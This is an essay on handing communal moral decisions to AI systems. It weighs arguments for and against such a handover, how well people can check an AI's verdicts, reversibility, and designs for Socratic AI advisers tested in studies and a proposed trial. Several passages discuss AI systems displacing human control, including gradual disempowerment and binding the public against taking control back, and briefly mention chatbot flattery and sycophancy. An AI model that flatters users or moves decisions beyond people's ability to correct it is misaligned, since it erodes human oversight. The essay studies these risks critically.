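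Checking an AI system's moral conclusions would be easier if there were no moral truths independent of people. In that case, Bentham's Bulldog would have AI systems follow a compromise among the views people would hold after ideal reflection, as if each view had seats in a parliament. The systems would have to predict those views, and the conclusions of groups that actually deliberated would provide some evidence of whether the predictions were accurate. A society that had stopped deliberating would have less of that evidence.

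### What people's ability to check is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much the case for delegating depends on people checking the AI's answers. Suppose that moral questions have right and wrong answers, that people correct every error they catch, and that they never overturn a right answer. People working alone are right 70% of the time. A skilled public catches half of the AI's errors, and an unpractised one catches a tenth.

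| Who decides | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 70% | 70% |
| AI alone | 90% | 60% |
| AI, checked by a skilled public | 95% | 80% |
| AI, checked by an unpractised public | 91% | 64% |

When the AI is good, delegating beats deliberating unaided by at least 20 points, and the public's skill adds little. When the AI is poor, a skilled public still does better with it than without it, but an unpractised public does worse. An unpractised public gains from delegating only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time, while 40% is enough for a skilled public.

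People may not know which column applies to them. Suppose they review ten of the AI's decisions in the area where it is wrong 40% of the time. The skilled public would have about a one-in-nine chance of finding no errors. The unpractised public would have about a two-in-three chance, and if it found none, it might reasonably conclude that the AI's decisions were sound.

If an unpractised public delegated every decision without knowing which ones the AI judges poorly, it would still be right more often than people deciding alone, unless the AI was poor at more than 78% of the decisions. But this average can hide errors that repeatedly affect one group. If the AI is poor at judging the claims of people who have just moved to the town, it will treat newcomers badly every year, and the town may never find out.

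The skilled public's advantage depends on noticing mistakes that the AI misses, but people may share many of those mistakes because the AI learned much of what it knows from them. Suppose that people share four fifths of the AI's errors and catch half of the rest. They then catch a tenth of all its errors, no more than the unpractised public does. Practice at defending the prejudices they share with the AI would not help them catch more, though meeting people with different experience might.

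AI systems can also share errors with one another. Bentham's Bulldog suggests requiring models from rival developers to agree before a plan goes ahead, so that no company can take power through its own AI. If three models are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, a verdict on which all three agree is right 99.9% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, that figure stays at 90%. Today's leading models give very similar reasons for their moral verdicts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

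The example has assumed that people never overrule a correct answer. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they would, and compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison has some force. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a skilled public gains five percentage points by catching errors, but loses them all if it overturns one in eighteen right answers. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, overturning about one in two hundred right answers cancels the gain. In chess, teams of a person and a program could for a while beat a stronger program playing alone, but programs then improved until people had nothing to add.

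In chess, though, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and the result shows who was right. The errors that Bentham's Bulldog most wants AI systems to correct are ones that people do not want corrected. People would object to the correction as loudly as they would to a terrible mistake by the AI, so their objections might not show whether the AI was right.

The law professor Thomas A. Smith has written an essay on how a public falls out of practice. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), he shares Vallor's worry that deferring to a machine throughout a career may erode the abilities on which human control depends, even if each decision to defer was sound. He adds that institutions make this worse when they demand reasons only from people who depart from the machine's recommendation. The council could ask its officials to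 justify accepting the AI's ranking as well as changing it.

### Adam Smith's impartial spectator

Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* draws on the economist and philosopher Adam Smith to argue against moral deference to AI. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith held that people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. They build up this spectator over years of noticing how others react to them, and it comes to restrain them even when nobody is watching. A person who asks what ChatGPT recommends has consulted a kind of spectator without doing the imagining. The institute fears that such people will lose the ability to produce moral judgements and will only be able to receive them.

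The essay gives the example of a parent answering small children's questions. If a child asks why the sea is salty, an AI may well explain it better than the parent. But if the child asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two, a clumsy answer from the parent may be worth more than a perfect one from a machine, because both parent and child learn from the attempt.

Like Tang's gym comparison, this concerns *b* and does not explain why the loss should outweigh a much better decision. The institute comes closer to explaining that when it defends partial sympathy. Advocates of deference complain that people care too much about an identifiable victim and too little about thousands of distant ones. The institute reads Smith as saying that concern for strangers grows out of attachment to family and neighbours, so a morality that treated those attachments as errors would destroy its own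 source.

Smith knew how weak sympathy for distant people can be. He imagined a European who would lose more sleep over the coming loss of his little finger than over an earthquake that swallowed China. But Smith added that a decent man would not sacrifice all those lives to save the finger, because the spectator within him would condemn it. This shows that people can check their own partiality without an outside authority. It does less to answer Bentham's Bulldog, who complains that people neglect distant suffering, because the man in the example does nothing for China.

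The institute also uses Smith's warning against the "man of system", a planner who arranges people like chess pieces and forgets that each person has their own "principle of motion". Smith had human planners in mind, and his warning applies as much to a council with a fixed points formula as to an AI. In response to a similar worry, Bentham's Bulldog argues that if the best policy were to leave people largely alone, a wise AI would know it. This assumes the AI has already passed the tests that nobody knows how to carry out.

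### Who is entitled to decide

A town's residents might object to handing decisions to an AI even if they were certain it would decide well, because they would no longer govern themselves. Bentham's Bulldog gives three replies. First, democracies already hand power to representatives, exclude children from voting, and let experts choose which cancer treatments to develop without asking people who know nothing about cancer, which suggests that taking part in decisions is valuable mainly for its results. Second, people could keep control of the solar system and let AI systems decide what to do with the rest of the universe, which few people have strong wishes about. Third, if digital minds with interests of their own come to outnumber people, denying them political rights would disenfranchise far more beings than handing decisions to AI would.

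Existing forms of delegation differ from handover in ways that matter to the people concerned. Voters can remove a representative, children grow up and get the vote, and patients can refuse a treatment that experts developed. In *Rule Over None* (2014), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that democracy matters because it lets people live together without some of them being subordinate to others. Obeying a machine may not make anyone subordinate, since people don't feel inferior to traffic lights. But Bentham's Bulldog would give AI systems political rights because their interests might count, and people could be subordinate, in Kolodny's sense, to beings whose interests count.

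Votes for digital minds also raise a practical problem, because a company could copy a program a million times before an election, and whoever controlled the copying would control who made up the electorate. Voting rules would have to limit the number of copies or the weight of their votes, and people would presumably have to agree on those limits before the handover.

Finally, Bentham's Bulldog argues that even if participation matters in itself, the harm of disenfranchising one person is small compared with the benefit to billions of digital minds. This resembles Enoch's view that high stakes can oblige people to defer to whoever is more likely to be right. The difference in numbers is far smaller in the town. Its 20,000 residents might reasonably accept the AI's ranking if it would spare ten people a stay in hospital, but prefer to decide for themselves if it were only slightly better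 than their own.

Amodei's public position gives self-government more weight than this. Castro quotes him as writing that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient. Taken literally, "never" would rule out even a handover that saved many lives and barely reduced anyone's freedom. But supporters of handover have not shown how people would consent to it, and expecting it to happen is no substitute for consent. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball's claim that many in the industry expect AI to take charge because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good.

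### Handing over less, or for a time

A council can limit which decisions it delegates and for how long. It could let the system rank the households with clear claims and keep the disputed ones for a public meeting. It could also adopt the system's ranking for a year and require a vote to renew it. Bentham's Bulldog supports gradual handover, and would like an early handover to include a legal way for people to take back control, comparable to a constitutional convention.

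A legal right to take back control is of little use to people who cannot tell when to use it or could not run things afterwards. In the example, the unpractised public usually failed to notice that its AI was wrong 40% of the time. Reversibility therefore depends on people keeping some of the skill that delegation may weaken. It also depends on their keeping enough leverage to enforce their decision, and the concern behind gradual disempowerment is that they would lose that leverage.

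Bentham's Bulldog denies that human control is the safer starting point. Human institutions have entrenched terrible practices for centuries, so it is not obvious why people should hold power first and perhaps pass it to AI later, rather than the reverse. But a town that waits a year can still hand over next year, probably to a better system, whereas a town that hands over now may find it harder each year to resume control. By waiting, the town loses whatever better decisions would have achieved in the meantime, which is a good reason not to wait for certainty.

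Reversibility is also in tension with the main argument for handover. People would be most likely to take back control when the AI's decisions offended them, and those decisions include the corrections for which Bentham's Bulldog wants the handover. Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed whether people should instead "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not act on a foreseeable temptation. Binding themselves this way would protect bad decisions from public anger as well as good ones, so it makes sense only if the checking problem has been solved.

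### The long reflection

Some philosophers would postpone the most consequential choices until people understand them better. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed that humanity should make itself safe from permanent catastrophe, then take as long as it needs to work out what sort of future would be best before committing to one. This second stage is called the "long reflection". Ord expected ordinary life to continue during it. Not everyone would spend the time on philosophy, and people could still reduce poverty or cure diseases.

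William MacAskill also defends the idea of a long reflection in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thinks it unlikely to happen in full, but treats it as an ideal to approach by keeping options open and letting different ways of life compete fairly. Paradoxically, he notes, a society may have to entrench a few rules, such as those that protect free debate, to prevent any set of values from taking over permanently. The economist Robin Hanson objects that only something like a world government could stop people from making irreversible choices for so long, and it might never give up that power.

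Ord and MacAskill share Bentham's Bulldog's fear of locking in today's values, but their proposal does not require AI systems to make the decisions. AI could still help with the reflection and might make it much shorter. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to make quick progress in philosophy because philosophy needs few experiments. If the only purpose of reflection is to reach the right answer, and people have some way of recognising it, a few months of AI work might replace centuries of human argument. But if people also need to understand the answer and accept it as their own, reflection can move only as fast as they can follow the reasons.

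A council cannot reflect for centuries before allocating this year's forty places. It can treat each year's rule as provisional, record objections and reconsider them in the spring, but that will not help an applicant who dies on the waiting list in the winter.

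## AI designed to leave people better at moral reasoning

To take a decision back from an AI system, a town's residents must be able to tell when the system has gone wrong. Some researchers think AI could help train them to do this. They propose systems that would improve people's moral skill, even if the systems gave answers more slowly or not at all.

### Taking the tool away

In Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, suggested how to recognise tools that leave people more capable. He calls these tools complementary and gives the example of the abacus, which expert users can eventually put aside and replace with an imaginary one. People who lose a calculator or a satnav, by contrast, are "no better than when we started". Krakauer calls these tools competitive, but "substituting" is clearer, since they take the place of the user's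 own ability. Taking a tool away and measuring what people can do without it shows which kind it is.

DemNext applies this test to citizens' assemblies, but counts a tool as competitive only if people's ability gets worse. Neither version accounts for what people would have learned otherwise. Suppose residents score 50 on a test of moral reasoning, and would score 55 after two months with a chatbot or 62 after two months of public meetings. The chatbot is complementary under both definitions, but if the town replaced its meetings with the chatbot, residents would score seven points lower than if the meetings had continued.

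Unaided moral reasoning matters even when people have AI, because AI advice is sometimes wrong and people could lose access to it. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, distinguish improving someone's abilities from giving them a useful tool. A calculator, for example, gives people correct answers without making them better at mathematics, and most people are happy with that. DemNext adds that a calculator may even free its users for more advanced mathematics, which a test of mental arithmetic would miss. But people can rely on a calculator because it is almost never wrong. DemNext also points out that a town could lose access to its AI system if the supplier raised its prices or a political dispute cut off the service.

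### What automation costs an assembly

Nobody has run this test on most assembly software, so DemNext has to reason about whether each use is likely to strengthen or weaken people's abilities. It thinks some automation barely weakens them. Live translation, for example, lets a resident who speaks little English follow the debate about the care scheme without taking away anyone's practice in deliberating. DemNext puts transcription, captioning and scheduling in the same class. Scheduling may be less clear, since a resident who phones forty neighbours to agree on a date learns something about organising people.

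Other automation deprives people of some practice but may still be worthwhile. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, the 40 members of a citizens' assembly deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, software gave each member a summary in their own language, which a facilitator had reviewed. The members missed some practice in summing up, but they gained a common text that they could question and correct together.

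DemNext's last class is automation that destroys what it is supposed to deliver. Some online forums use AI to soften harsh remarks before anyone else reads them. This may prevent quarrels among strangers, but the same software could be self-defeating in an assembly, where members can't learn to respond to a neighbour's anger if they never see it.

DemNext admits that it has no general answer for the case where a tool produces a measurably better recommendation that the members understand but could not have reached themselves. If the town's residents must write a new rule next year without the tool, the practice they missed by using it will matter more than if the decision were a one-off.

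### An assistant that asks questions

The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant in 2020 as an alternative to advisers that work out answers for their users. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) developed the idea further and called the assistant SocrAI. The user gives a first answer to a moral question, the assistant looks for weaknesses in it, and the user replies or revises the answer. The user makes the final decision.

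Suppose a resident says that newcomers should wait longer for home care because they have paid less into the town. SocrAI might ask whether she knows what newcomers have paid, what she means by a newcomer, and whether that includes a woman who grew up in the town and came back last year. It might then ask whether a resident of fifty years who never earned enough to pay tax should also wait longer. She could keep her view, but she would have to explain her reasons more fully.

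Lara contrasts this with Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, whose users don't need to understand how its advice follows from their values. Lara therefore expects that users who lost the advisor would make the same decisions as they did before they had it. Krakauer describes people who lose a competitive tool in the same way.

SocrAI would hold users to standards of reasoning instead of moral principles. It would press them to get their facts right, use words precisely, argue validly and consider the main ethical theories. It would also warn them about moods or surroundings that might distort their judgement, and help them imagine what other people think and feel. In 2021 Lara expected developers to build it by adapting systems such as IBM's Project Debater and OpenAI's GPT-3. Today anyone can ask an ordinary chatbot to question them this way, so technology is no longer the main obstacle.

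Neutrality is harder to achieve than Lara suggests. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, observe that the assistant moves towards substantive moral content when it tests whether a judgement is ethically plausible, even if it presents that content neutrally. The original proposal also has the assistant ask for one ultimate criterion behind all of a user's judgements. Many philosophers think there are several basic moral principles and no deeper one that ranks them. If a resident believes that need and patience both count, and that she must weigh them afresh each time, such an assistant would treat her as confused even if she was right.

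Even neutral questions can steer people, because the assistant chooses which claims to question. DemNext describes a related problem with Cartographer, an app that assembly members in Japan use after hearing an expert. Each member uses the app to work out what they think and what they don't yet understand, and each table views the results on a screen before discussion starts. Shutaro Aoyama, one of the app's developers, warns of "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience design), where such a system can compose a coherent view for its users and hand it back as if it were their own.

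A Socratic assistant could also train people well and still do little for the town. Someone who learns to defend a position well may use the skill to protect a prejudice. Talking to a machine also gives no practice in answering a neighbour whose mother is on the waiting list. Lara accepts that people often put up with Socratic questioning because they feel part of a group that is learning together, and that SocrAI could hardly provide that feeling.

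### Inspiring instead of commanding

Asking questions is one way to make people think, but how people take the words may matter more than how they are phrased. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) give the example of Rahij, who can tell Sonja that it is raining, in which case she has to trust him, or point at the window so that she sees the rain for herself. Landes and colleagues want AI moral advisers to do the equivalent of pointing. They call such systems "inspiration machines", as opposed to "authority machines", which give advice for the user to follow as it stands.

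A source can inspire someone without being reliable or even sincere, so it matters less that nobody can vouch for a chatbot's moral verdicts. In another example from the paper, Rahij always jokes that Sonja has got the statistics in her latest paper wrong. One day the joke makes her think back over her analysis, and she finds a real mistake. She relies on her own knowledge of statistics, so it doesn't matter that he knew nothing about the error. A chatbot could help the council in the same way by asking whether the care scheme had overlooked people too ill to fill in the form, even if it understood nothing about fairness.

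According to Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, what matters for an inspiration machine is that users treat its output as something to think about, but phrasing everything as a question doesn't ensure this. "Are you sure you want to order the steak?" can be an instruction. A statement can also prompt thought, as when a chatbot asserts that eating steak is right because it gives the most pleasure, and the user realises that this was their own reason and that they no longer find it good enough.

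Users need to trust the system enough to consider its advice but not so much that they simply obey it, which leaves designers a narrow range to aim for. In the British experiments on everyday dilemmas, participants followed recommendations given without reasons about as much as those given with reasons, which suggests that too much trust is a serious danger. Even a system that asks questions instead of making recommendations may not avoid this, because users can often guess which answer the questions favour.

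Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also set themselves a demanding standard. They count something as moral enhancement only if it gives people better motives, so that they do what they ought to do for its own sake. Greater moral skill alone is not enough. They give philosophical reasons to expect understanding to improve people's motives, but no evidence that conversations with an AI system do so.

### Arguing the other side

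On the most divisive questions, people may avoid anyone who would challenge them. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, describe a prototype called CONSIDER that supplies an opponent. By "radical" disagreements they mean those, such as disputes over abortion or immigration, in which people's identities are at stake and talking rarely brings the sides together. The user goes through five stages:

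1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified.
2. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user confirms or corrects.
3. Another agent writes a profile of an opponent, with core values, specific claims and commitments that the opponent would not give up.
4. A third agent argues with the user from that profile. It asks questions as well as objecting, and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values.
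5. Further models analyse the transcript. They show the user where the sides agreed and differed, which moral concerns came up, and how ready the user was to admit uncertainty.

The separate profile guards against sycophancy. If one agent invented the opposing view as it went along, the user's phrasing might gradually shape that view until it was easy to rebut.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues take CONSIDER's aim from John Stuart Mill, who gave three reasons in *On Liberty* for listening to opponents. They may be right, they may have part of the truth, and even if they are wrong, answering them shows people why they hold their own view. People can get all of these benefits without changing sides, and CONSIDER does not aim to make them more moderate. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of views about immigration may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or impressed by the machine.

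The researchers let sixteen experts try the prototype in February 2026 and listed risks from the discussion, but they have not yet tested it on ordinary users. Two of the risks follow from the tool's main attractions. Arguing with CONSIDER has no social consequences, so people may come to prefer it to arguing with each other. It also puts users' beliefs into clear words, so regular users may start to borrow its words instead of finding their own. The researchers describe the tool as preparation for conversations with people, and users can correct the summary, which gives some protection against borrowed wording.

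An opponent may also harden people's views, or turn the exercise into a contest they try to win. The final analysis could make that worse if users treat their humility rating as a score. They might then learn to sound uncertain, and a person who is rightly certain that torture is wrong should not get a lower rating for saying so.

CONSIDER would also need changes before the town could use it. It gives each user a single opponent, but the argument about home care has at least four sides. The opponent is also a profile rather than a real person, so a resident could defend the waiting list for an hour against even a well-built profile without facing anyone who would lose a place because of the list.

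### An AI teammate in a group

In the designs so far, one person talks to a machine. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, instead put AI into group discussions. They studied 217 university students in 93 groups of three. Thirty-one groups were all students, and the other 62 each had two students and a GPT-5 agent posing as a third. The agent was supportive and sought consensus in some groups, and was contrarian and questioned what people said in others.

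The groups had ten minutes to discuss by text chat how to program a self-driving car for an emergency. The car could swerve and kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians, stay on course and protect the passenger, or choose at random. Two coders sorted the students' claims. A student's reasoning score was the share of their claims that came with a reason, a qualification or both. "Protect the pedestrians" would count toward this share only with an addition such as "because they never agreed to the risk."

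Students with a supportive AI scored 0.86 on average, compared with 0.76 in the all-human groups. Those with a contrarian AI scored 0.77, which is not a measurable difference. The gain from the supportive AI is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, but the confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.18 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the true effect could be very small. The groups with an AI had one person fewer, but that probably doesn't explain the gain, because the contrarian groups also had only two students.

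The score measures only the form of an argument, so a bad reason counts as much as a good one. Groups with either kind of AI also moved less between moral themes. Jin and colleagues take this to mean that the AI kept the discussion focused, but they use the same measure to judge how widely a group explored, so it could equally mean that the AI narrowed the conversation.

None of this shows that the students kept any skill. The coders scored discussions in which the AI took part, and a supportive partner might draw out reasons that people would not bother to give without one. Straight afterwards, the students chose again and explained their choice in writing, this time alone, but they were not tested again later. Their written explanations were not reliably more complex after working with either AI. However, students who had reasoned better in the discussion did write slightly more complex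 explanations. The analysis adjusted for how well each student had reasoned, so it could have hidden a benefit that came through better reasoning.

The deception also limits how far the results apply to real assemblies. Fewer than three in ten students in the AI groups detected the AI. Members of a real assembly would have to know about it, and they might argue differently with a teammate they knew was a machine.

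### The search for a later test

No trial of these moral advisers seems to have tested people weeks later, on new cases and without the AI. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on preparing for political discussion. In Revel's experiment, people who first examined their views with a chatbot then had somewhat better discussions with other people. This suggests that some benefit outlasts the chatbot conversation, at least within one session.

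Enríquez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Enríquez in which an AI asked people to spell out the arguments for their own position, without giving them new information. Participants took less extreme positions and behaved more cooperatively towards the other party's supporters. They seem to have changed because they got better at seeing other perspectives, not because their arguments improved. If so, SocrAI's logic lessons may be less useful than its attempts to help people imagine how others think. But a less extreme position is not evidence of greater skill, for the reason Hohnen-Ford and colleagues give.

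The best evidence from outside morality is still the trials of AI in teaching that tested students on exams without the AI. Those results, and the better scores of people who asked for hints instead of answers, make it plausible that an AI adviser that asks questions could build moral skill. They can't establish this, because moral reasoning, unlike an exam, has no agreed marking scheme.

### Rules for developers

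Until such trials exist, developers have to rely on principles. Enríquez and colleagues propose four for AI in democratic deliberation:

- Agency and autonomy. The system informs people's choices without making them or pushing people towards a conclusion.
- Mutual respect. It helps people who disagree to stay civil, but doesn't suppress the disagreement.
- Equality and inclusiveness. Everyone can take part, whatever their language or education, and nobody dominates.
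- Augmenting active citizenship. The system helps people to find information, state their views and understand each other, but does not do the citizens' part for them.

They use the last principle to distinguish finding agreement from producing it. Residents learn something about one another when software shows them which of their comments have support on both sides. A system that writes the consensus statement for them, as the Habermas Machine does, risks replacing their effort to find agreement.

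They also suggest that systems offer several options instead of one, leave AI help off until someone asks for it, and require people to approve anything AI has written. Each safeguard adds a little work at a point where a user might otherwise just accept the output.

The principles can conflict, and Enríquez and colleagues do not rank them. Suppose a resident who writes poor English gives an AI system a rough note and gets back a polished letter to the council. This serves equality, because the council may take her as seriously as it would a retired lawyer. But DemNext counts such drafting as competitive, because she has not worked out the argument herself. It would prefer the system to ask her which experience lies behind her view. The choice should probably depend on how much time she has. She needs the letter if the council votes tomorrow, but a six-week assembly would give her time to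 learn to make the case herself.

For formal decisions, Enríquez and colleagues adopt a stricter rule from the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali, who argue that language models should be kept at a distance from such decisions. Models may still help in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, organise and hold leaders to account. In the town, a chatbot could help families understand the care scheme and prepare objections, but it would not rank the households or vote.

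Lazar and Manuali's rule is harder to apply than to state, because a formal decision begins before the vote. If councillors read only an AI summary of three hundred comments, the model has already affected which objections they know about. The rule protects the final vote and the council's responsibility for it, but it would not by itself ensure that councillors or residents had done any of the thinking.

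Companies that train general chatbots set rules for them, and these rules affect far more people than any specialised adviser does. Under the constitution Anthropic released in January 2026, Claude should be wary of promoting its own views and should encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Anthropic reasons that one model talking to so many people could shift the opinions of a whole society. On divisive political questions, Claude should by default keep its opinions to itself, as many professionals do with the public. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly directed models to avoid flattery, pursue no agenda of their own and present the main views fairly on contested questions.

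Anthropic accepts reliance on AI that a user would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but they should get a different sort of help if they have said they want to improve their skills. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to moral advice, because people who ask whether they owe their sister an apology rarely mention wanting to become better at moral reasoning.

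A model can also follow all these rules and still do much of the user's moral reasoning for her. If a resident asks about the waiting list and gets a fair summary of four positions, she is free to choose between them, but the chatbot has already identified what matters in the situation. Noticing that is part of moral skill, and she would get more practice at it if the chatbot first asked her what she thought was at stake.

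### Whether anyone would use them

One objection to such systems is that people want answers. In the prompts that Cheng and colleagues examined, people mostly asked for verdicts, and people offered a choice of chatbots tended to prefer a flattering one. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai accept that following advice is easy, that having one's inconsistencies exposed can be infuriating, and that people expect digital assistants to make life simpler. Lara thinks the willing users will be those who already share some of Socrates' belief that an unexamined life is not worth living, but those people probably need a Socratic assistant least.

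Hohnen-Ford and colleagues suggest building the function into general assistants, which would switch to a more structured conversation when a morally contested question came up. This would reach people who would never look for a special tool, but it could also annoy them. A man deciding tonight whether to visit his dying father may need kindness and a direct answer, and if one company's chatbot makes him debate the question first, he can switch to another's.

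Asking a little of many people could raise average moral skill more than a demanding adviser that few people use. Suppose, using invented figures, that a specialised adviser raises its users' moral skill by 10 points, but only 1% of adults use it. The average gain across all adults is 0.1 points. If ordinary chatbots asked for the user's own view before answering, and this raised skill by 1 point in half of all adults, the average gain would be 0.5 points. However, one question may achieve nothing if people type "don't know" to get past it.

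Some people may also want more of a challenge than they usually ask for, like the chat donors who overestimated how often they asked for considerations instead of verdicts. They might agree in advance to a setting that makes them answer a moral question before the AI does, much as people set up automatic transfers to savings on payday. They could switch it off when they needed a quick reply.

The objection is weakest where people have already agreed to do some work. Members of the Japanese assemblies use Cartographer because it is part of the programme, and students use a questioning tutor because their teacher assigns it. Schools, citizens' assemblies and hospital ethics committees could adopt such tools without first winning over the public. The tools would reach fewer people than a general chatbot, but ethics committees and assemblies include people who are about to make collective decisions.

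### A trial that could test a design

A trial of a questioning chatbot would need to compare it with the chatbots that people use now and with the human discussion it might replace. Researchers could randomly assign about 2,300 adults to four groups. Each group would spend 40 minutes a week for eight weeks on a series of disputes like the one over home care, with the same briefing papers:

| Group | What participants do each week | People recruited |
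|---|---|---|
| Questioning chatbot | State a view, then answer questions from a chatbot that never gives a verdict | 490 |
| Ordinary chatbot | Use a general chatbot in any way they like | 490 |
| Discussion | Talk in a fixed group of five, without AI | 865 |
| Reading | Write down an opinion alone, without AI | 490 |

With these numbers, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the questioning chatbot and any other condition. That is half the size of the effect that Jin and colleagues found during discussion. Detecting it requires about 390 people to finish the study in each condition. The discussion condition needs more because members of a small group influence one another, so five of them provide less information than five people working separately. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, 19% of the variation in reasoning scores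 lay between groups. If the same is true here, groups of five need about 1.76 times as many people. The table also allows for a fifth of participants dropping out.

One week after the last session, and again six months later, everyone would work without AI on cases they had not seen before. The researchers could measure five things:

- Noticing. Participants list what matters in the case, and raters who don't know which group they were in count the relevant points.
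- Understanding opponents. Participants write the best argument for a view they reject, and people who hold that view judge whether it is a fair account.
- Consistency. Participants judge the same case twice, some days apart, with irrelevant details changed.
- Checking. Participants review ten AI recommendations, some with planted faults, such as counting one hardship twice. Researchers count both the faults they catch and the sound recommendations they reject.
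- Discussion. Participants talk with strangers who disagree with them, and raters score how well they answer one another's reasons.

The researchers would need to choose one main outcome in advance. Five measures, three comparisons and two dates would give them 30 tests, and on average one or two would look significant by chance even if the chatbot had no effect. Checking would be a good choice because it matters most for the argument about handing over decisions.

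Comparing the questioning chatbot with the reading group would show whether its questions add anything to thinking alone. If people who used the ordinary chatbot did worse than the reading group, that would be the first direct evidence that AI advice deprives people of practice in moral reasoning. The comparison with the discussion group comes closest to measuring the opportunity cost. The questioning chatbot might do better than the ordinary one but worse than a five-person discussion. In that case, it would suit residents who can't attend meetings but would be a poor reason to cancel the meetings.

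Participants in such a trial would use the questioning chatbot because the researchers had asked them to, so good results would not rebut the objection that people prefer quick answers. After the six-month test, the researchers could give participants free access to both chatbots for a month, without paying or instructing them, and record which one each person opened when they had a moral question of their own.
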